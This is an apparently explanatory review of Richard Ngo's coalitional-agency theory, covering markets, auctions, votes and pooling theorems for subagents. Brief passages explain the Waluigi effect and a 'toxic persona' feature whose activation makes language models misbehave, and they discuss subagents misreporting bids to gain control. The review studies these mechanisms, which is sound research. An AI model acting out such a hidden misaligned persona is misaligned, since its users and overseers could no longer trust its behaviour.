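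The market works less well if traders care about how the agent acts on the prices. A part that wants to stay at home could buy shares in "rain" to discourage the agent from going out. It would lose money to better-informed traders and couldn't keep this up forever, but it might accept the loss once for a decision it cares about a great deal.

### An auction for actions

Ngo sees an important difference between using a market to make predictions and using one to choose actions, even though active inference treats actions as predictions. A part that expects a complicated plan to happen can profit by predicting any piece of it, but a part that wants the plan to happen needs every piece to go right. For example, a holiday requires booking the train, booking the hotel and getting up on time. One plan must control all of these actions, because deciding each separately could leave the agent with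 a hotel room and no train ticket.

Active inference agents choose the plan with the lowest "expected free energy", a measure that favors plans likely to fulfill the agent's firm predictions or teach it something. Ngo says he is confused about how this works, but he suspects that picking the highest-valued plan encourages each subagent to exaggerate the value of its own plan. He proposes an auction instead.

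Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, provide the model for it. They describe a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, which faces a long series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. A BRIA must meet two conditions:

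- Its own estimates of its rewards must not be too high on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if its rewards in those tests fall further and further short of its promises in total.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even one that has lost everything eventually gets another chance.

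For example, suppose a hypothesis with a wealth of 1 always promises 0.8 but delivers only 0.5, while a rival promises 0.6 and delivers it. If we ignore the allowances, the first hypothesis wins with a bid of 0.8 and its wealth falls to 0.7. It wins again with a bid of 0.7, which leaves it with 0.5. It can then bid only 0.5, so the rival wins with a bid of 0.6.

If one option can easily be shown to guarantee a certain reward, a BRIA learns to get at least that much on average. It also copes with problems that refer to the agent itself, which matters if parts of a mind have to reason about one another. In one such problem, the first option gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. A BRIA learns to take the first option. No agent could always know the value of both options and take the better one, because whichever it took, the other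 would be better.

Ngo defends the auction by arguing that a rational subagent never bids more than the reward it expects. One reader objected that a subagent might overbid to mislead the others and gain more later. The BRIA construction limits this, because overbidding uses up wealth while rivals keep receiving their allowances. But its guarantees concern the long run, and a subagent that won control briefly could still do something irreversible.

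Underbidding is also a problem because winners in BRIA's auction pay their own bids, as in the sealed-bid auction described earlier. BRIA's hypotheses bid what they promise, but strategic subagents would bid less. Oesterheld and colleagues note that an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid would work just as well. In a one-off auction, that rule removes the reason to underbid.

BRIA falls short of what Ngo needs in two ways. First, a BRIA tries to maximize only the reward from its current decision, but a holiday takes many decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that auctions for bundles of decisions could address this. Second, all the hypotheses compete for the same kind of reward, but subagents may disagree about what deserves a reward.

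### A vote on values

A prediction market can't settle disagreements about values, because no later event can show whether honesty matters more than comfort. Ngo therefore proposes a vote, using a model from moral philosophy.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) ask how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is right. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. They call this voting rule "proportional chances voting", while Ngo calls it random ballot voting.

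In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner, and her parliament has a hundred delegates. Forty care only about human welfare and want the pork pie she would enjoy most. Thirty care about vertebrates but not clams, and want linguine with clams. Ten care about all animals and want lentil curry. The remaining twenty object only to pork. Few delegates rank the curry first, but none strongly object to it, so they expect the delegates to settle on it. Even a small group has some chance of winning, so the others have a reason to offer it a deal.

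Ngo lists three notable features of this system:

- Because it involves chance, it avoids Arrow's theorem, which shows that no way of combining rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.
- It encourages subagents to form pairs around compromises, and those pairs to join with others, until they form a hierarchy of coalitions.
- It produces a probability distribution over outcomes. This is also how active inference represents goals, so the agent can judge a plan by how far its results differ from the outcome of the vote.

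Ngo also mentions a drawback, which is that a subagent can start from an extreme position to extract bigger concessions.

The compromises are also harder to secure than this list suggests. In an example not taken from Ngo or from Newberry and Ord, two parts of a mind have one vote each. Each part values its own favorite option at 1, the other's favorite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. The table gives the average result for the first part, then for the second.

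| | Second part votes for the compromise | Second part votes for its favorite |
|---|---|---|
| First part votes for the compromise | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.35, 0.85 |
| First part votes for its favorite | 0.85, 0.35 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If both parts vote for their favorites, each gets 0.5, so both would gain by switching to the compromise together. But a part that breaks the deal while the other keeps it gets 0.85, because it has an even chance of getting its favorite and otherwise gets the compromise. Each part does better by voting for its favorite whatever the other does, so the compromise needs a binding agreement, as do Ngo's promises between past and future selves.

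Repeated votes could help the parts keep the deal if they can see how the others voted. If each part would respond to a betrayal by voting for its own favorite from then on, keeping the deal is better for a part as long as each vote matters to it at least 43% as much as the one before. That condition is plausible for everyday choices but less so for a single decision with very high stakes.

Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain as if the vote were a lottery, but the option with the most votes then wins. This avoids the risk that chance selects an option almost everyone hates. They acknowledge that delegates in a real parliament would notice the deception over time. Ngo's subagents learn from experience, so they would probably notice it too, which makes the method hard for Ngo to adopt.

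It is also hard to choose how many decisions to put into one vote. When delegates vote on each decision separately, they can't give way on one they barely care about in return for getting their way on one they care about a lot, and they may end up with a series of choices that all of them like less than some other series. Newberry and Ord observe that a single vote covering every decision in a lifetime would solve this but would be far too complicated to hold.

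### The coalitional agency hypothesis

Ngo conjectures that if utility maximizers bargained over how to make decisions together, they would often settle on something like his combination of market, auction and vote. He calls this the coalitional agency hypothesis. Market prices would then serve as the group's beliefs, and voting results as its goals. This would fix the drawback of incentive-compatible procedures, which otherwise provide neither.

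The main support he offers comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two players with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both. He proves that the machine's policy is Pareto optimal only if it gives more weight over time to the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. A player's weight at any moment is

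starting weight × probability the player gave to the observations so far

In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They can agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs, more than the 20 from sharing. If the robot starts by weighting them equally and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. A robot that kept their weights fixed could not carry out this bet.

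Ngo sees this as evidence that bargaining tends to produce some form of prediction market. The ratio between Critch's weights does change in the same way as the ratio between two traders' wealth in a market where traders divide their wealth among the possible outcomes in proportion to their beliefs.

But the result supports much less than the whole hypothesis. The players already know each other's beliefs, and they choose a complete policy rather than a procedure such as an auction or vote. Critch lists incentive compatibility among the problems still to solve, since players might misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do without a deal. When the players have the same beliefs, his result reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum of utilities, the arrangement Ngo set out to replace. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai,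 Critch and Russell, 2018) later gave a more precise version for sequences of decisions.

The result is also hard to combine with a separate vote on values, because in Critch's framework a player who predicts badly loses influence over the machine's goals as well as its beliefs. Ngo doesn't specify whether a subagent that loses money in the market should also lose votes. If it should, a subagent that predicts the weather badly could lose its say on whether honesty matters.

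### One agent that listens, and parts that overlap

Vladimir Nesov, a longtime LessWrong contributor, doubted that agents need to be built from coalitions. He argued that a single agent could decide which other agents or computations to listen to, commit to using their answers before knowing them, and then act as a coalition of them would want. Ngo compared this to claiming that economists don't need the concept of a company because individuals could make separate contracts with one another. One HR policy is easier to describe than thousands of agreements between pairs of employees, and some effects, such as political fights over the policy, are hard to see without treating the company as a unit. He added that anyone who talks about an individual has already decided which coalition of parts to treat as one individual.

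Nesov answered that economists shouldn't define individuals as companies either, and that individual agency might already contain what Ngo wanted from coalitions, though he called this mostly an intuition. Ngo's comparison is a good defense of describing agents as coalitions, but it is weaker evidence that minds need internal markets or votes, since the concept of a company is useful to economists regardless of how companies make decisions.

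Nesov also suggested replacing Ngo's separate mechanisms for beliefs and values with two markets of the same type. He drew on Jeffrey-Bolker decision theory, in which an agent assigns each event a probability and a second number that behaves like a probability. Nesov calls this second number "shouldness". An event's expected utility is its shouldness divided by its probability, so an event with a shouldness of 0.3 and a probability of 0.2 would have an expected utility of 1.5. One market could set the probabilities and the other the shouldness.

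This is more elegant than Ngo's design, but nothing outside the agent would settle the bets in the second market. Nesov accepted that their outcomes would depend, somewhat circularly, on what the coalition eventually decided. He noted that similar problems already arise in Garrabrant induction.

Another reader objected that real subagents overlap. For example, one might consist of components C, D and E, and another of C, E and F. The reader thought such shared components seem a more natural route to cooperation than votes or markets. Ngo agreed that subagents share many facts and experiences. He thought his mechanisms might select which shared components the subagents use to coordinate, since a goal that wins a vote is probably one that most of them can understand. Overlap still makes it harder to assign credit in a market, because a good prediction by C could be credited to either subagent's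 account.

### Goals as models of the world

In February 2026, Ngo moved further from utility functions in *On Goal-Models*. A goal-model is the same kind of thing as a world-model, but it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate", partly because he doesn't know exactly what a world-model is.

Ngo describes utility functions as global but shallow, because they score every possible world by a few simple features, such as how much people consume, and goal-models as local but deep. An architect with a cathedral in mind knows how its parts should fit together, but may be unable to score every building that falls short, or to weigh a chance of one flawed cathedral against a chance of another. Ngo compares an agent with a goal-model to a rocket that keeps correcting its course toward a target without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

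Steering works best near the goal. A student who wants to run a large company is too far from that goal to steer toward it and must first choose among career plans. Ngo suggests that people make such choices by steering too, by picking the plans that best fit their idea of who they are. One reader asked where these identities come from, and the reply was that they build on earlier identities and ultimately on whatever the brain's chemistry once rewarded.

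A commenter on *On Goal-Models* thought goal-models would help when an agent discovers that something it values doesn't exist, as Ngo's medieval believer did. A goal-model includes how the parts of a goal relate to one another, which gives the agent more to rebuild from than a list of scores. But goal-models also create a difficulty for the 2025 design, because a subagent that can't score imperfect cathedrals can't work out how much to bid for a plan that would produce one.

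Ngo still wants an account of how parts of a mind reach agreement. He objects that saying a world-model just generates predictions is like saying a parliament just generates laws, because it leaves out the interesting part, which is the bargaining inside. He considered a method that finds the single distribution with the least total inconsistency among the parts, but he is wary of any global measure and would prefer the parts to resolve most conflicts locally.

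*Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, a reply to Ngo from the same month, focuses instead on how much control one part of a mind has over another. For example, a process that wants caffeine might start a smaller process to get coffee, only to find that the machine is broken and tea would do. The coffee process should then stop rather than push for a trip to the coffee shop. Minds therefore need ways to manage the subagents they create, such as giving them blind spots or being able to shut them down. The post warns that close management makes subagents weaker, and recommends choosing ones whose own values make them cooperative. Ngo's markets and votes apply mostly to parts that nobody manages, so the two accounts may be compatible.

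A commenter on the post who had spent about two decades in computational cognitive neuroscience raised a more basic challenge to Ngo's picture of the mind, arguing that the human brain can do only one piece of strategic planning at a time. On this view, goals compete for control of the planning system, but they don't plan against one another while they wait. Others disagreed, citing self-deception and the many drives that seem to conflict over whether to go to bed. One example was a person trying to save money who felt tempted to buy a pizza quickly, before noticing the price.

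The example fits either view, since the desire for pizza may have controlled the planning system at that moment. If human goals do take turns, most strategic interaction in a human mind is between the goal in control now and the goals that will take over later. Ngo's evidence from humans would then support his argument about promises between selves more than the idea of a market or a vote among parts that all bargain at once.

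## What has been proved and what has been observed

Nobody has yet proved much about Ngo's combination of market, auction and vote. The existing theorems concern a simpler model of a coalition, from *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026), a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML. The model is an attempt at the mathematical theory that Ngo's four-step plan starts with.

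### Agents as probability distributions

The model takes from active inference the idea that an agent predicts the outcomes it wants. An agent is a list of probabilities, one for each possible outcome, and none of them is zero. For a language model, the outcomes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) it could produce next. An agent's utility for an outcome o is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome:

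U_i(o) = log P_i(o)

Lee and colleagues use the logarithm because standard training adjusts a language model to maximize the log-probability it assigns to its training text.

Agents form a group by merging their distributions. A linear pool takes a weighted average of the probabilities. For two agents whose weights β1 and β2 sum to one, it is

P(o) = β1·P1(o) + β2·P2(o)

A logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities instead, each raised to the power of its weight, and divides by a constant Z so that the results sum to one:

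P(o) = P1(o)^β1 × P2(o)^β2 / Z

Suppose two agents have equal weights, and one gives an outcome a probability of 50% while the other gives it 0.01%. The linear pool gives the outcome about 25%, but the logarithmic pool gives it about 0.7% before rescaling. Under logarithmic pooling, each member can therefore nearly veto an outcome by giving it a very low probability. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) notes that linear pooling tends to preserve disagreement, while logarithmic pooling usually produces a sharper distribution.

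The group is also a probability distribution, so it can join a larger group. This meets Kulveit's requirement that a whole and its parts be the same type of object. Replacing a member with subagents that pool to the same distribution and split its weight leaves the group's distribution unchanged.

An agent gains from joining if its average utility is higher when outcomes follow the group's distribution P than when they follow its own:

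E_P[log P_i] > E_{P_i}[log P_i]

### When every member gains

With only two outcomes, the members can't all gain. Suppose one part of a mind gives going out a probability of 60% and another gives it 80%. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives it about 71%. Both parts favor going out, so the first gains because 71% is higher than its own 60%, and the second loses because 71% is lower than its own 80%. If the two parts favor opposite outcomes, both lose.

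Linear pooling can't benefit every member, no matter how many outcomes there are, because the members' gains, weighted by their influence, never add up to more than zero. This limit applies to the random ballot voting that Ngo proposed in 2025 if each subagent votes for an option with the probability its own distribution assigns to that option, since the result is then a linear pool. By this measure, such a vote can't leave every subagent better off unless they bargain first.

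With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit every member. In an example not from the paper, two parts of a mind both want to spend the evening asleep. If they have to stay up, one would rather read and the other cook. The table gives the probabilities of reading, cooking and sleeping when the two parts have equal weights.

| First part | Second part | Logarithmic pool | Effect on each part |
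|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, 3%, 90% | 3%, 7%, 90% | 4.6%, 4.6%, 90.8% | Gains about 0.006 nats |
| 30%, 10%, 60% | 10%, 30%, 60% | 18.3%, 18.3%, 63.4% | Loses about 0.07 nats |

A nat is the unit of utility when the logarithms are natural. In the top row, pooling makes sleep slightly more likely, and each part gains more from this than it loses from the shift from its second choice to its third. In the bottom row, the parts care less about sleep and disagree more about the rest, so each loses more from the compromise than it gains. Linear pooling would leave sleep at 90% in the top row, and each part would lose about 0.017 nats.

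Lee and colleagues also prove that for some sets of agents, no choice of weights lets every agent gain. An agent can also gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. For instance, someone may do well in a hard-working team while the part of them that wants to sleep loses out. A scale-free theory therefore can't assume that a bargain that suits a group's members also suits their subagents.

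Another theorem is that any distribution can be split into any number of different subagents that pool back to it, so the existence of a split is no evidence that a network really has parts. Requiring every part to gain would rule out some splits, but Lee and colleagues don't give a method for finding the right one in a trained model. They acknowledge that the parts in their theorems need not match anything a person could recognize or locate in a network.

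### The Waluigi theorem

Ngo had said that a successful theory should explain the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model toward a good persona makes the opposite persona easier to bring out. Lee and colleagues treat a model as a logarithmic pool of personas, where "Luigi" is a good persona and "Waluigi" is one that tends to make Luigi's preferred outcomes less likely.

When the personas' weights change slightly, the change in an outcome's log-probability is roughly the sum of each persona's change in weight times its pull. A persona's pull is how much more it favors that outcome than outcomes in general. If Luigi's weight rises but the model's overall behavior barely changes, either an opposing persona must have gained weight or other personas that pull the same way as Luigi must have lost some.

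Suppose, with invented numbers, that Luigi and another helpful persona each pull toward polite answers with a strength of 1, Waluigi pulls toward rude ones with the same strength, and a neutral persona pulls neither way. Training raises Luigi's weight by 0.1 but leaves the model exactly as polite as before. Waluigi's weight could have risen by 0.1 while the neutral persona's fell by 0.2, or the other helpful persona's weight could have fallen by 0.1 while Waluigi's stayed the same.

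The theorem depends heavily on the condition that behavior barely changes, but developers usually train a persona in order to change behavior. Lee and colleagues defend the condition by noting that fine-tuning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty does limit change, but the most direct way to make a model nicer within that limit would be to reduce Waluigi's weight, and the theorem covers only training that raises Luigi's weight by a set amount. People also report that Waluigi becomes easier to bring out with a prompt, which is different from having a greater weight. The theorem shows one way the effect could arise, but not that it does arise this way.

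Lee and colleagues also prove, in the same approximate setting, that bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than only reinforcing Luigi, for the same amount of change to the model.

### What the model leaves out

The model uses each subagent's true distribution, so it leaves out dishonesty, the problem that Ngo's markets and auctions were meant to solve. A group that pooled this way would again have to trust what its members report. The logarithmic pool also gives the group a weighted sum of its members' utilities, the arrangement from Harsanyi's theorem that the essay criticized. But it avoids the result in which one person gets all the cake, because the group picks outcomes at random from its distribution instead of always taking the one with the highest utility.

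The measure of gain also rewards certainty. Lee and colleagues show that an agent's gain equals

its own uncertainty − the group's uncertainty − the divergence of the group's distribution from its own

The divergence is never negative, so an agent can gain only by joining a group that is more certain than it is. This makes some sense for goals, since someone who slightly prefers one restaurant to two others may be happy with a group that always goes there, though not if they like variety. It makes less sense for beliefs, because a forecaster who thinks rain is 60% likely would count as better off in a group that is sure of rain, whatever the weather turns out to be. The model uses one distribution for both goals and beliefs, so it can't treat the two cases differently.

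### Personas inside language models

Lee and colleagues ran no experiments to support their theorems, but other researchers have looked for personas inside language models. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied ten traits in five opposing pairs, such as outgoing and solitary. For each trait, they prompted a model to show it and then to suppress it, and took the average difference in the model's internal activity. Adding this difference to the model's activity made the model show the trait more, and subtracting it usually had the opposite effect. Adding the differences for "outgoing" and "compassionate" together raised both traits, and the differences for opposing traits pointed in roughly opposite directions.

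Some traits were much harder to bring out than others. On a scale from 0 to 100, strong steering raised carelessness from 2.8 to 96.2 but self-interest only from 7.7 to 20.8. Feng and colleagues attribute the small rise in self-interest to safety training. If the Waluigi effect were strong for self-interest, one might have expected training against selfishness to make the trait easier to bring out.

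These results fit a theory in which personas combine by addition, but they don't test it. Opposing traits could be two ends of one scale inside the model, with no separate subagent at either end. A test would be to train a good persona into a model while limiting the overall change, then measure whether the opposing persona had become stronger, but *PERSONA* doesn't include this experiment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature, which is the closest thing to a Waluigi in this research. The feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and activating it artificially makes a model misbehave. This is good evidence that a model can represent a bad character as a unit, but not that the character has goals of its own or bargains with others.

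Other findings suggest that personas are not very separate. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 characters and found that the characters differed mainly in how far each was from the model's default assistant. Those farthest from it included bards and ghosts. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared a small model's default assistant with four roles it played, including a janitor and a dog. The roles kept a core of features associated with the assistant, whereas characters in stories the model wrote did not. This supports the earlier objection that real subagents would overlap, and makes it doubtful that these personas resemble a group of distinct members.

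### Agents that seem to have no subagents

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of agents, argued on LessWrong that many capable agents are not coalitions. A basic chess engine, for example, searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula. It has clearly separate beliefs and goals, and no subagents.

His other example comes from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes, favors simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI would need unlimited computing power, but a rough approximation of it has learned a variety of games from scratch.

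Wyeth also asked where the division into subagents stops. If every agent consists of agents, it never does, and even a material made of molecules might count as an agent. Ngo answered that it stops at subagents with tasks so simple that they rarely need new concepts. One might exist only to pick up a cup within the next second, with a utility of 1 for success, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking the cup over. Ngo is willing to call such a subagent a utility maximizer of very limited scope. This answer is sensible, but it isn't part of the mathematics, where every agent can be split again without end.

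Ngo had cited the cells of an animal as subagents, but Wyeth attributed the division into cells to physics. As a cell grows, its volume increases faster than its surface area, so a very large cell couldn't exchange food and waste quickly enough. Computers don't have this constraint, and their transistors are not agents. Wyeth also argued that the pattern of agents made of subagents skips levels within the body, since a kidney seems less like an agent than its cells do.

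The Portuguese man o' war seems more favorable to Ngo. It resembles a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms, each specialized for a job such as floating, stinging or digesting. But Wyeth argued that these organisms cooperate so closely that they have become gears in a single machine, and that the best way to predict the colony is to treat it as one ordinary agent. He expected strong optimization to turn the subagents of any mind into such gears.

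The example shows that a coalition can produce a unified agent. Ngo doesn't deny this, but the example undermines the idea that the parts must keep bargaining. Coalitional agency can predict something new about behavior only if the subagents stay independent enough for their disagreements to affect what the whole agent does.

Wyeth's last argument was that the best machine learning systems don't look like coalitions. He wrote that leading game-playing agents are not several agents joined together and that mixture-of-experts models don't seem worthwhile. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of many blocks of the network, called experts. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Wyeth's remark about these models no longer holds, because by 2026 the design was standard for large open-weight models, including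 Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

Mixture-of-experts models support Ngo's theory less than their name suggests. Developers adopted the design because it reduces the computation needed to run a large model, and they train the router and the experts together for the same objective. Nobody has shown that the experts have goals, let alone that they negotiate.

### Ngo's reply and Wyeth's change of mind

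Ngo left aside the examples from biology and machine learning because he thought the differences in intuition were too large to settle in writing. He replied instead with the example of Stockfish, a chess program that will play a move that breaks every rule of thumb because it has calculated so many continuations. An agent that can't calculate so thoroughly needs protection from its own clever plans. One subagent may produce an elaborate plan that another can't fault on the plan's own terms but, from experience, expects to fail. Forcing both to use one set of concepts could lose that warning, much as a merged political party may neglect something that one of its founding parties cared about.

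Ngo accepts that coalitional agents and agents like AIXI become alike in the limit, but he thinks this happens only once an agent can plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess, which he places well beyond superintelligence. Until then, he expects coalitional agency to describe agents much better.

The reply gives a good reason for a mind to keep several incompatible models, but less reason for those models to have interests of their own. Wyeth had already suggested that a mind could keep many models without conflict between them, and that design would still provide the warning while avoiding the drawbacks of conflict.

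They also disagreed about whether a coalition would last. Wyeth thought the subagents might pick a leader at random and become an ordinary utility maximizer. Ngo answered that this is very far from the Pareto frontier, which is true if the subagents value compromise, but not if their utilities are linear, as in the cake example. Ngo also argued that countries that fall into dictatorship tend to be overtaken by countries that don't. Another commenter doubted this because democracies have been dominant only since about the eighteenth century and might lose their advantage once AI can replace most workers.

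Wyeth later partly changed his mind. He became increasingly convinced that Bayesianism, the view that an agent should hold probabilities and update them on evidence, is not a complete theory of intelligence. It works best when the truth is among the hypotheses an agent considers, and he came to doubt that this is ever the case for an agent that is part of the world it models. He now saw more merit in methods that combine experts with partial knowledge, with Garrabrant induction as an extreme case. But he remained unconvinced that coalitional agency was the right direction. His new view supports Ngo's use of a market for beliefs more than it supports subagents with competing goals.

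### Whether one scale is special

Even if minds are coalitions, the same theory may not hold at every scale. The commenter who argued that evolution gives the parts of one animal a special reason to cooperate likewise argued that training favors the scale of the single model, because developers mostly train language models one at a time. Models also learn from human writing and may pick up the human pattern from it. Groups of people small enough for everyone to know one another can work without the hierarchies that larger groups need.

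Another commenter proposed that selection determines how widely agents cooperate and how far ahead they plan. Ants in a colony mostly cooperate because they survive or fail as a colony, and a company can invest for ten years if no rival could bankrupt it sooner. The commenter thought this didn't explain how millions of strangers can build a country together, which seems to require people to extend their values far beyond the groups that selection favored.

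These objections count against a theory that predicts the same behavior at every scale, but less against one that uses the same rules at every scale and accounts for how much the parts' fates depend on one another. Such a theory could predict close cooperation within an animal and more rivalry within a company. Neither Ngo's essays nor the 2026 theorems include a measure of this dependence yet.

The human mind should be the easiest place to check, but commenters disagreed about how it works. One, with a background in computational neuroscience, accepted that goals compete in parallel but thought they do so through simple learned associations. On this view, someone who has had unpleasant replies online may feel an urge to close the website before posting, without any hidden part of them having planned it. Another commenter thought that neuroscience points to subagents that argue for different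 plans, and compared them to political parties that split and merge.

The neuroscientist conceded that all the evidence is indirect, and most of the examples on both sides came from introspection. The answer also depends on what counts as a subagent. A lasting urge to close a website would qualify under the definition that Lee and colleagues use, which includes any probability distribution, but not in Ngo's essays, where subagents can foresee a conflict and bargain over it.
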